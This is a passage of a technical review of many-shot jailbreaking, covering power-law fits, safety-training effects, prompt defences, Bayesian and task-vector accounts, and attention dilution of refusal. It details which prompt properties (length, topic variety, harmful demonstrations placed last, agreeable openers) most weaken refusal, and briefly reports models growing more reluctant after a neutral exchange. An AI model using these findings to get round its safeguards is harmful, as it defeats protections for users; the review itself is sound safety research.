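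- **α** is the exponent, which sets the speed of the fall. Each doubling of n divides the first term by 2^α.
- **K** is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows. For a one-word answer, a floor of 0.7 would keep the probability below about 50% however long the prompt was.

The table applies the formula to a single one-word answer, with α = 0.5, K = 0 and two illustrative values of C.

| Demonstrations | Negative log-likelihood, C = 8 | Probability | Negative log-likelihood, C = 16 | Probability |
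|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 1 | 36.8% |

A smooth curve can therefore look like a sudden failure. With C = 16, someone who tested only up to four demonstrations would see the model almost never comply, even though the negative log-likelihood had already halved.

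In the table, doubling the intercept C means that the prompt needs four times as many demonstrations to reach the same probability. In general, the number needed grows by a factor of 2^(1/α), which would be 16 if α were 0.25. A higher intercept can therefore delay the jailbreak considerably, but it doesn't stop it unless the demonstrations needed no longer fit in the prompt. Lowering the exponent to zero would stop it at every length, and so would a high enough floor.

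In Claude 2.0, the exponents were similar for violent, deceptive, discriminatory and illegal content. Changing the labels that mark who is speaking moved the intercept considerably but hardly affected the exponent. To study how the model handled unfamiliar labels, Anil and colleagues calculated a vector for the difference between the usual "user" and "assistant" labels, then replaced the labels with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at those words came to line up with the correct role. Earlier exchanges can therefore change how the model represents later ones, though this result is about format, not compliance.

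The simple power law has no finite value at n = 0, so it can't describe a prompt without demonstrations. An appendix therefore includes a bounded version, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which stays fairly flat until n approaches the constant n_c. This version fitted answers to questions about psychopathy well even for short prompts, but its extra parameter makes a good fit easier to get.

### Does the same curve mean the same mechanism?

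Anil and colleagues found power laws for harmless tasks, which they took as some evidence of a related mechanism. They tested the base model from which Anthropic had made Claude 2.0 on six datasets covering logic, trivia, common sense and similar subjects.

Power laws also appear without any demonstrations. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fits them to repeated sampling, in which a researcher gives a model the same problem k times and counts a success if any attempt works. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell as a power of k for small Pythia models on mathematics problems and for jailbreak attempts on most of the Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models tested. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was an exception.

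In repeated sampling, the model does not learn between attempts, so if a problem has a fixed chance p of success, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. A power law can appear only after averaging over problems of different difficulty. Anil and colleagues' curves are also averages over many questions, so part of their shape could arise in the same way, and the model could switch from refusal to compliance on individual questions more abruptly than the average suggests.

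The shared curve is therefore weak evidence for a shared mechanism. It is consistent with the task hypothesis, but many other gradual processes would also produce it. A stronger test is to change the model and check whether both kinds of learning change together.

### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points during Anthropic's ordinary safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, making harmful replies less probable at a given number of demonstrations, but neither reduced the exponent.

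They then trained models specifically against many-shot jailbreaks. For supervised fine-tuning, they built prompts with up to ten demonstrations, combining harmless and harmful questions with harmless and harmful answers. They always trained the model to give a harmless final reply, whatever the demonstrations showed. They tested the trained model with up to 30 demonstrations. The intercept rose again, but the exponent hardly changed.

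The same training left the effect of harmful demonstrations largely intact, but harmless demonstrations no longer made harmless replies more probable, because the model already gave such replies by default.

For reinforcement learning, the team used a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations. This training also raised the intercept but did not change the exponent, even when many-shot prompts made up half of the training mix.

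Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on a few replies, which could by itself make the test replies less probable. To check this, the team directly adjusted the sharpness of Claude 2.0's predictions. The best setting lowered the intercept, but by far too little to explain its rise during reinforcement learning.

These results fit Davidson and colleagues' suggestion that later training leaves the older mechanism for learning from demonstrations largely unchanged. Safety training would add a tendency to refuse, and demonstrations would weaken it at the same rate as before. Anil and colleagues warn that if many-shot jailbreaks rely on the same circuits as useful in-context learning, it may be hard to block them without also damaging that learning.

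Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, where they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. These included many-shot prompts ending in appropriate replies, ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles. Half of the many-shot prompts used unfamiliar labels for the speakers. On three of four test sets, the slope became flat or slightly positive, so extra demonstrations no longer made harmful replies more likely. On the fourth, the slope became shallower but stayed negative.

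Fine-tuning also improved the replies. With the longest prompts (28 demonstrations for one test set and 48 for the others), an automatic judge rated 56% to 79% of the original model's replies to harmful questions appropriate, compared with 96% to 99% of the fine-tuned model's. On a test in which the demonstrated assistant insults the user, the share rated appropriate rose from 4% to 100%.

The models also had to learn from examples alone to label sequences of ones and zeros by parity, and the fine-tuned model did this about as well as the original. At least on this task, fine-tuning can therefore block the harmful effect of demonstrations without a general loss of in-context learning. The harmful effect and ordinary in-context learning could still share a mechanism, because the fine-tuned model might infer the harmful task and then refuse when it recognises a many-shot prompt.

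Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier results to the unfamiliar labels in their training data. Without those labels, the model didn't generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may also matter. They trained on up to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers and tested on up to 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on ten and tested on 30. The newer results don't show whether the slope would stay flat on prompts much longer than those in training. On the test set where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would begin to work again at around 256 demonstrations.

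They also tried to resist the jailbreak by adding vectors to the model's activations, such as a vector for the difference between user and assistant text. Every vector was either too weak to help or disrupted ordinary in-context processing along with the jailbreak. We would expect this if the jailbreak and ordinary in-context processing share parts of the network, but a badly chosen vector could also disrupt both.

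### Defences in the prompt

A developer can also defend against the jailbreak by adding text to each prompt, without changing the model's weights. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on Claude 2.0. One placed 20 harmful questions with refusals at the start of the prompt. The other added a warning before and after the prompt that the model might face a trick question and could refuse. With 205 harmful demonstrations, the refusals lowered the jailbreak's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while the warnings lowered it to 2%.

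The warnings contain no demonstrations, so the model doesn't need contrary examples to resist. Their position may explain much of the difference. One warning came at the very end, and Chen and colleagues later found that a single refusal placed there was also highly effective. Anil and colleagues did not test the opening and closing warnings separately.

The effect of demonstrated refusals may also depend on the developer's other instructions. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a few safe demonstrations increased the rate of safe replies by up to 4.5% when the instructions described the model as a safe assistant, but reduced it by up to 21.2% when the instructions described safe answering as a task. The jailbreaks in that work were not many-shot prompts.

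Extra demonstrations can also make a model less useful. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) added eight harmless demonstrations to every prompt for models that process text and images. Average scores on ordinary tests fell for every model, for example from 79.1 to 76.8 for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

### Demonstrations as evidence

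The Bayesian account explains the rise in compliance as a change in belief. It assumes that a model learns many behaviours during training and uses the prompt to infer which one applies. These behaviours are called latent concepts because the prompt doesn't state them outright. In a many-shot jailbreak, the two candidates could be refusing harmful requests and answering them.

Bayes' rule gives the odds after n independent demonstrations:

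odds of compliance = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each factor r is a likelihood ratio, the probability that a compliant assistant would produce the demonstration divided by the probability that a refusing one would. A compliant assistant is far more likely to give a harmful answer, so r is above one for harmful demonstrations. Safety training lowers the prior odds that the assistant is compliant, and harmful demonstrations raise the odds again. Researchers usually work with log odds because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

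Suppose safety training sets the prior odds of compliance at 1 to 1,000 and each demonstration multiplies them by four. Compliance becomes the more likely behaviour after five demonstrations, since 4⁵ is 1,024. Training that made the prior odds a thousand times lower would only raise the number needed to ten. Under the power law, however, doubling the intercept multiplies the number of demonstrations needed instead of adding a fixed number.

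Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this account into a formula for the probability of the next example. With two candidate tasks, it amounts to

p(n) = w(n) P₊ + [1 − w(n)] P₋

P₊ is the probability of the example under the demonstrated task, P₋ is its probability under the alternatives, and w(n) is the model's belief in the demonstrated task after n examples. The belief depends on the prior odds and on how far P₊ exceeds P₋. Another parameter lets an example count for more or less than one full Bayesian update.

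The first test of the formula used small transformers trained on sequences of symbols from five random processes. Fine-tuning the models on one process suppressed the other four, but putting examples of a suppressed process in the prompt could bring that behaviour back. With little fine-tuning, the fitted priors changed a lot while the models' knowledge of each process stayed much the same. More fine-tuning also eroded their knowledge of the suppressed processes.

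Arora and colleagues next compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions, using HarmBench requests and questions about harmful personality traits. The fitted prior for unsafe behaviour was lower in the instruction-trained model, but with enough examples the fitted belief approached its maximum in both. They conclude that this training made the harmful behaviour initially less likely but no harder to learn from the prompt. They suggest that safety training may use too little computation, relative to the initial training, to change more than the prior.

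This conclusion depends on parameters from a fitted curve, and other formulas fit almost as well. The table gives the average error of four formulas as a share of the average probability. In the first test, the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest. In the second, they fitted each formula to whole curves from seven instruction-trained Gemma and Llama models.

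| Formula | Predicting the rest of the curve, small models | Fitting the whole curve, Gemma and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic curve | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Bayesian law | 4.9% | 16.3% |

The Bayesian law better predicted the rest of the curve from a few points, but most of the differences for Gemma and Llama were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

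Zhang and colleagues applied a similar formula directly to jailbreaks. They assume a "safe" and a "harmful" mode of answering, where each harmful demonstration raises the log odds of the harmful mode and each harmless one lowers them. Similar demonstrations partly repeat the same evidence, so a varied set shifts the odds more. This gives another explanation for why demonstrations from a single category failed in Anil and colleagues' topic test.

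To check the assumption of two modes, they grouped the hidden states that Qwen3-VL-8B produced under different kinds of prompt. With a penalty for complexity, two groups described the states better than one, three or four. But the two groups could reflect differences between the prompts, so this is only indirect evidence for two modes of behaviour.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, one refusal worked far better at the end of a prompt than at the start. This is a problem for simple versions of the account in which each example contributes a fixed amount of evidence, because moving an example shouldn't then affect the total. A Bayesian model can accommodate the result by assuming that the assistant's behaviour may change during the conversation, which makes recent examples more informative, but it would need further assumptions about how fast the behaviour changes.

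### Predicting when the behaviour switches

Bigelow and colleagues have tested the Bayesian account in most detail, using the formula introduced earlier:

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

In Bayesian terms, steering (am) shifts the prior preference b, and the N demonstrations supply the evidence.

The unusual term is N^(1−α). Independent examples should each add the same amount of evidence, so the total should grow in proportion to N. Bigelow and colleagues discount later examples to match the power laws in earlier work. They assume that the negative log-likelihood of the nth example, above its floor, is An^(−α). Adding this up over N examples gives roughly

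A N^(1−α)/(1 − α)

so γ = A/(1 − α). When α is 0.5 and γ is 1, the first 25 demonstrations contribute 5 units of evidence, and it takes another 75 to contribute the next 5.

Suppose that b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The table shows the result without steering and with steering worth +2.

| Demonstrations | Log odds | Probability | Log odds, steered | Probability, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
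| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 11.9% |
| 16 | −2 | 11.9% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 36 | 0 | 50.0% | 2 | 88.1% |
| 64 | 2 | 88.1% | 4 | 98.2% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% | 6 | 99.8% |

Without steering, the two behaviours are equally likely at 36 demonstrations, because the gap is 6 and √36 = 6. Steering of +2 reduces the gap to 4, so they become equally likely at 16 demonstrations. Steering of −2 would raise that number to 64, as would safety training that lowered b by 2.

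Three of the five personas tested were harmful (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), and two were forms of nihilism. The close fit in Llama 3.1 8B largely held in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Predictions for held-out data correlated with the models' probabilities at 0.98 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma. The correlations for the crossing points were 0.91 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma.

The formula also worked when the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model favoured from the start, such as an interest in science.

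Bigelow and colleagues held out some steering strengths but no prompt lengths, so they always fitted the formula to data from the full range of demonstration counts. The correlations on held-out data show that the formula can predict the effect of a new steering strength, but not that a fit to short prompts can predict behaviour on long ones. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to averages over 100 prompts and didn't try to predict behaviour on individual prompts.

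The formula also doesn't reproduce the power law behind its discount. In the unsteered example, going from 9 to 36 demonstrations lowers the negative log-likelihood from 3.05 to 0.69, a factor of about 4, and going from 36 to 144 lowers it to 0.0025, a factor of about 280. A power law with a floor of zero would give the same factor both times. The probability is already near 100% with 144 demonstrations, so the difference barely affects the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities.

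### Does this compete with function vectors?

The Bayesian account describes how the model's belief should change with the evidence, while the function-vector account describes which parts of the network carry the result. Both could be true if attention heads compute a task vector that represents the model's current belief. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) adopts this combined view, treating a task vector as a stand-in for the latent concept that the model infers from the demonstrations.

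Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested the link in small transformers that they trained from scratch. One task was to predict rolls of a die with unknown bias, and the training data contained only a few kinds of bias. The researchers could therefore calculate exactly how strongly a perfect Bayesian should believe in each one. With three tasks, the residual stream at a middle layer was approximately

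state ≈ average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + (part for the current token)

where θ₁ to θ₃ are the task vectors and the weights β are positive and sum to one. As the sequence grew, the weights closely followed the ideal Bayesian beliefs. When the researchers replaced them with weights of their own choosing, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. For the dice, the average discrepancy from the target mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03 on a standard measure of the difference between distributions. In these models, the task vectors carried out the Bayesian calculation, or at least a large part of it.

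Yan and colleagues also looked for the pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, using statements from the collection that Bigelow and colleagues used. They built task vectors for three personas. As they gave the model more statements from one persona, up to 128, the weight on that persona's vector rose from one third to 0.95, while the weights on the other two fell to nearly zero. This result is observational, because the researchers didn't change the weights to see whether the model's behaviour changed too. They also couldn't compare the weights with an ideal Bayesian's beliefs, because nobody knows what those should be for these personas.

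The link to harmful compliance is uncertain for two more reasons. The task vectors here are averages of the whole hidden state, so the results don't show that function-vector heads produce them. On unfamiliar tasks, the small models used directions nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. Many-shot jailbreaks probably count as familiar tasks, because a model learns to answer requests before or while it learns to refuse some of them, but no one has checked this.

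If compliance and refusal are two such tasks, weight would shift from the refusal vector to the compliance vector, so refusal would weaken as compliance strengthened. The output would look as if a growing compliance vector had cancelled a fixed refusal signal, but the cause would be a change in the model's estimate of which task applies.

### Does the evidence keep growing?

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the evidence can grow without limit, whereas in the toy model with an averaging head it levels off. Anil and colleagues cite a theorem by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that is closer to the formula. It shows that if a model updates on its prompt in a Bayesian way, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of.

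A plateau in success rates doesn't settle which is right. Zhang and colleagues separate the model's belief from its behaviour:

success rate = p_s + (p_h − p_s) × belief in the harmful mode

Here p_s and p_h are the chances of a harmful answer in the safe and harmful modes. Even when the belief reaches 100%, the success rate levels off at p_h, which can be well below 100% if the model sometimes fails or gives a harmless answer. The plateau that Chen and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B would fit this formula as well as it fits an averaging head. Curves that level off are common on harmless tasks too. *Context Scaling* (2026) describes a law by Montgomery and colleagues in which performance on three tasks levels off as the prompt gets longer, at a point that depends on the task.

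In the toy model, safety training should strengthen refusal and so lower the limit, whereas in the Bayesian model it should lower the prior, so that compliance rises later but reaches the same height. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in the floor K during supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which favours the Bayesian model. This evidence is not strong, because estimating a floor requires data close to it, and their tests after targeted training stopped at 30 demonstrations.

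Measuring the size of a task vector may not help either. In Yan and colleagues' models, the weights can't exceed one, so they level off even if the log odds keep rising. When the log odds go from 4 to 6, the weight rises only from 0.982 to 0.998.

Steering against the demonstrated behaviour would be more informative. In the worked example, returning to even odds requires a steering contribution of −4 at 100 demonstrations and −14 at 400. If the evidence levelled off, a fixed amount of steering would be enough however many demonstrations were added. Bigelow and colleagues' data provide a partial test. With many demonstrations, the models almost always gave the demonstrated answer at every steering strength in the range where steering worked predictably. Beyond that range, their answers moved towards an even split between "yes" and "no" whatever the prompt had shown, so stronger steering of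 this kind couldn't show whether the evidence was still growing.

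## Could a long context weaken refusal without any task being learned?

The averaging and Bayesian accounts both assume that the model takes something from the demonstrations. Passive dilution doesn't need that assumption. In its strongest form, refusal depends on a few heads that look for harmful words in the final request and write a refusal signal in proportion to the attention those words get. Suppose the harmful words have a total weight of 500 (the sum of their exp(s) values) and every other token has a weight of 1. If there are L other tokens, the harmful words' share of the attention is

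share = 500/(500 + L)

The share is 50% when L is 500 and 10% when L is 4,500, regardless of what the other tokens are. The longest prompts in Anil and colleagues' main test have nearly 70,000 tokens, and at that length the share is 0.7%.

If the model refuses only while the share is above some threshold t, it starts to comply when L exceeds 500(1/t − 1). For a threshold of 20% that is 2,000 tokens, and for 5% it is 9,500. The model would switch abruptly from refusing to complying on any single request. But requests differ in how much weight their harmful words carry, so the average success rate over many requests would rise gradually, as it does in real tests.

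The formula could also explain why safety training has limits. Training that doubled the weight of harmful words to 1,000 would double the prompt length at which the model complies, but a long enough prompt would still overcome refusal. In long prompts, the harmful words' share of attention is close to 500/L, so on logarithmic axes a larger weight moves the line up without changing its slope. This loosely resembles the finding that safety training changed the intercept of the many-shot curves but not the exponent, though those curves track the probability of a harmful reply, not attention. The start token's share of attention follows the same formula, and its fall could strengthen a compliance vector.

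This argument's weak point is its assumption that the weights stay fixed. A weight is the exponential of an attention score, so a head can keep the harmful words' share of attention constant in a prompt 100 times longer by raising their scores by ln 100, about 4.6, relative to the rest. A model trained on long texts could learn to do this, so measurements are needed to tell whether refusal is diluted in practice.

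### Do models overlook harmful text in long prompts?

Models get worse at finding harmful sentences as more harmless ones are added around them. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) gave Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B numbered lists of sentences and asked which were hateful, offensive or toxic. The number of harmful sentences stayed constant while harmless ones were added, up to a total of 200 sentences. As the lists grew, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they flagged were harmless.

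The proportion of sentences the models flagged stayed close to the true proportion, but the models were poor at identifying which sentences were harmful. Attention may not be the only reason for these errors, since a longer list also offers more wrong answers to choose from. Llama 3 did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third of the prompt and worst when they were in the last third, which the share formula doesn't predict.

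The strongest evidence for dilution comes from safety classifiers, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifiers, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. As the combined text grew from about 250 to about 32,000 words, the share of harmful texts they caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. Their average accuracy on safe texts hardly changed.

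To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the researchers filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage instead of harmless text. The detection rate then fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Length therefore caused some of the loss seen with harmless filler, but dilution caused most of it.

In six of the classifiers, Chen, Wu and Hu also measured attention from the position where the model gives its verdict. With harmless filler, the share going to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and with copies it rose. Across models and lengths, attention correlated with detection after controlling for length (partial correlation 0.56). The text had grown 128-fold, far more than attention had fallen, and attention was diluted less in some heads than in others. In each model, the 5% of heads that attended most to the passage accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention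 it received.

The team then tried to reverse the effect. Hiding everything except the harmful passage raised the detection rate from 47.8% to 70.2%, averaged over all lengths. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24.0%, so the gain did not come from shortening the text. Multiplying attention to the passage by eight in a selected 5% of heads raised the rate by 6.4 points, less than a third of the gain from removing the filler. The same change in random heads did not help, which suggests that attention to the passage in the selected heads has a causal role in detection.

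A classifier has to judge the whole text, whereas a chat model has to answer the last request, which comes right before the reply and has its own formatting. The added text in a many-shot jailbreak is itself harmful, so the prompt is more like the control with copies than the Wikipedia test. Suppose each demonstration contains harmful words with a combined weight of 500 and 340 ordinary tokens with a weight of 1 each. A head that responds to harmful words anywhere in the prompt would give them about 60% of its attention however many demonstrations there were, and the refusal signal wouldn't weaken. Dilution would work only if the relevant heads respond to the final request and ignore harmful words elsewhere.

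Dilution also depends on how a model combines information from different tokens. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, worked mainly with Falcon-Mamba, a language model without attention heads. When they averaged a harm score over all tokens, the average fell as they appended harmless sentences, then levelled off. Giving more weight to the tokens with high scores removed the dilution. An attention head that attends strongly enough to harmful words has a similar effect.

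Some evidence comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which measured a weaker refusal signal in reasoning models after long stretches of harmless reasoning.

### Does harmless text make models refuse less?

Length alone does not weaken refusal in every model. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. The agents received harmful tasks, such as fraud, followed by harmless padding of up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, though the results section describes the drop as roughly half.

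So only one of these three models clearly behaved as passive dilution predicts, and even that result is ambiguous. Grok 4 Fast's performance on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, which suggests that the padding disrupted the model generally. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals in other models also had little to do with safety training. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, padding hurt performance less when it came before the task than after it, and the demonstrations in a many-shot prompt all come before the request.

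A harmless conversation far too short to dilute anything can also make a model more reluctant. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine production models for blunt negative opinions about institutions, such as which one in a group deserved some criticism. In one condition, the model first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. That single exchange lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. Compliance fell from 29.3% to 10.8% in Claude Opus 5 and from 24.7% to 0.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

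These questions asked for opinions rather than dangerous help, so the models' reluctance may have a different cause from safety refusals. A factual first question may also lead a model to stick to facts. Still, an example of the assistant helping made the models less willing to help with the next request, whereas a general "comply" signal would make them more willing.

### Mixing harmful and harmless examples

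*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, by Sihui Dai and Mann Patel, is the sharpest behavioural test of these ideas so far. It varies the number of harmful and harmless demonstrations in a prompt. The assistant complies in both kinds, so they differ in what the user asks for. The table gives each account's simplest prediction.

| Change to the prompt | Passive dilution | General "comply" vector | Representation specific to harmful requests |
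|---|---|---|---|
| Replace harmless examples with harmful ones of similar length | No change | No change | More compliance |
| Add harmless examples and keep the harmful ones | More compliance | More compliance, or no change once the signal has levelled off | No change, or less compliance |
| Put the same examples in a different order | No change | No change, if all examples count equally | No change, if all examples count equally |

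Dai and Patel tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. They presented the demonstrations as earlier turns of the conversation, with the harmless ones first unless they were testing order, and cut each one off at 2,000 characters. One of 1,404 harmful requests from three public test sets followed the demonstrations. They ran every request twice with different random demonstrations and used an automatic classifier to identify refusals. They counted every other reply as compliance, so the figures include some useless or incoherent replies.

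The first test fixed the total number of demonstrations, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful proportion from zero to 100%. Compliance generally rose with the harmful proportion in Llama, OLMo and Gemma. GPT-OSS rarely complied at any proportion, and the differences between proportions were small.

Passive dilution can't produce that rise if the prompts are equally long. Harmful and harmless examples might differ in length or style, so Dai and Patel repeated the test with two other sets of harmless examples. One used safe requests that sound dangerous. The other used the harmful requests, rewritten to be harmless while keeping the same general sentence structure, and trimmed to match the harmful examples more closely in length. The trends were the same. A single vector for "the assistant complies" can't produce the rise either, because the assistant complies in every demonstration.

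In the second test, the prompt contained 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations, and the researchers added harmless ones. They summarised the results with a logistic regression:

log odds of compliance = b₀ + b₁ log(H + 1) + b₂ log(B + 1)

H is the number of harmful examples and B is the number of harmless ones. b₂ is positive if harmless examples increase compliance with the harmful request and negative if they reduce it. For easier comparison, the last column converts b₂ into the effect of adding 31 harmless examples, assuming natural logarithms.

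| Model | Compliance with no examples | b₂ | Odds of compliance after adding 31 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | multiplied by 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | multiplied by 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | multiplied by 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | multiplied by 1.12 |

If a model complied half the time, halving the odds of compliance would bring that down to a third of the time. So in Llama and Gemma, longer prompts made refusal considerably more likely when the extra text was harmless. Dai and Patel call this effect "dilution", meaning that harmless examples dilute the influence of harmful ones. Passive dilution of the refusal signal would instead make refusal less likely.

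An averaging head could produce part of this result. If it spreads its attention over all the demonstrations, harmless ones reduce the share that goes to harmful ones, and the vector it writes carries less of whatever is specific to harmful compliance. But this can only remove the effect of the harmful examples, and Llama's compliance fell below its level with no examples at all. Llama complied 33.8% of the time without demonstrations. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, which added tens of thousands of characters to the prompt, it complied only 16% to 20% of the time when the harmful ones came first, alternated with the others or were in random order.

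That result is hard to reconcile with passive dilution as the main mechanism in Llama, though a larger opposite effect could be masking a small dilution effect. OLMo's near-zero coefficient could also reflect two effects that cancel out. The harmless examples might draw attention away from the harmful request, which would weaken refusal, and equally from the harmful demonstrations, which would weaken the reason to comply.

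In Bayesian terms, OLMo is the easiest case to explain. An assistant that refuses harmful requests still answers harmless ones, so a harmless example is about equally likely from a compliant and a refusing assistant. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and it should change nothing. For Llama and Gemma, the ratio would have to be below one. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples strengthen the model's inference that it is playing a "helpful and harmless" assistant, but this is a guess because they didn't look inside the models. They also tentatively suggest that GPT-OSS's developers may have trained it against long runs of harmful examples but not against mixtures. GPT-OSS's positive coefficient is tiny, and it fits both passive dilution and a general tendency to comply.

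### Order, format and stage of training

Dai and Patel tested the effect of order by arranging 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five ways. In every model except GPT-OSS, compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the request, followed by alternating and random orders. It was lowest when the harmful examples came first or in the middle, with harmless ones on both sides. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS, order changed compliance by only one or two points.

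All five prompts are equally long and end with the same request, so a dilution effect that depends only on length would be the same in each, and so would an average that gives every example the same weight. An average that favours recent examples, as function-vector heads do on some simple tasks, would produce most of the pattern, but it fits less well with the finding that harmful examples at the start and in the middle worked about equally well. Compliance seems to depend on whether there are harmful examples close to the request, not on exactly how far back the others are. Recency doesn't fully explain the results either, because when three quarters of the examples were harmful, Gemma complied slightly more often with alternating examples (72.5%) than with all the harmful ones last (68.3%).

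The format test checked whether a model that refuses has stopped learning from the prompt. Every demonstrated reply began with the same words, either a neutral label or an agreeable phrase. When Llama refused the final request, it still began with the demonstrated words 86.9% of the time for the neutral label and 51.5% for the agreeable phrase. Gemma used the agreeable phrase in 52.1% of its compliant replies but in only 0.1% of its refusals.

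With a quarter of the examples harmful, Llama copied the neutral label almost every time, yet complied 10.5 points less often than with no examples. This is a problem for any theory in which the demonstrations produce a single "do as before" vector, because format and compliance must be at least partly separate in Llama. In Gemma, refusal seems to override the copied format, either because the model stops using what it learned or because a standard refusal has no place for it. The copying shows that in-context learning is active in these prompts, so a theory that omits it is incomplete. This isn't direct evidence against passive dilution, though, since a model could learn a format from the prompt and lose its refusals for an unrelated reason.

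The agreeable phrase also made compliance more common in Llama and OLMo and less common in Gemma, by 19 to 23 points. A few extra words per demonstration hardly change a prompt's length, so the models must have responded to the words' meaning or familiarity.

The last comparison was between three versions of OLMo that its developers published from successive stages of training. The first came after supervised fine-tuning, the second after direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse replies), and the third and final version after reinforcement learning. In the first version, harmless examples increased harmful compliance. The coefficient was +0.092, so 31 harmless examples would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. In the second and third versions, the coefficient was close to zero.

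The earliest version therefore behaved as passive dilution and a general "comply" vector both predict. Preference training removed the effect, even though the prompts were the same length. This doesn't rule out dilution, because the training may have taught the model to give harmful words more weight, which would also slow dilution. Alternatively, the earliest version may have learned refusal and helpfulness as two ends of one scale, and preference training may have separated them. Dai and Patel lean towards the second explanation but leave the question open. Comparing how strongly the refusal heads attend to the request in the two versions would help settle it. The result comes from a single family of models, because few developers release intermediate versions.

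### Examples on one topic and requests on another

If the demonstrations teach a task, what they have in common should determine how far the task extends. The mismatched-topic tests by Anil and colleagues support this. Varied demonstrations carried over to requests for deception, but demonstrations of discrimination alone did not. Most of the other categories they tested followed the same pattern, and team members who worked separately with their own code also found that variety mattered.

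Like passive dilution, a single "always comply" vector can't explain the difference, because the assistant complies just as readily in the examples about discrimination. The representation has to include some information about the kind of request.

A Bayesian learner would draw the same distinction. Suppose it considers two tasks, "answer harmful requests of any kind" and "answer requests for discriminatory content", and that harmful requests come in four equally common kinds. The probability that ten demonstrations are all about discrimination is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, under the broad task and 1 under the narrow task. Each further example makes the narrow task more likely, and under that task the learner has no reason to answer a request for deception. If the examples vary, a second topic rules out the narrow task. An averaging head would produce a similar result because the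 shared topic would remain in its average.

The two explanations differ in how transfer to other topics should change as a single-topic prompt gets longer. Transfer should get worse for the Bayesian learner, because the evidence for the narrow task keeps growing, but settle at some fixed level for the averaging head.

### Kim and colleagues' opposite result

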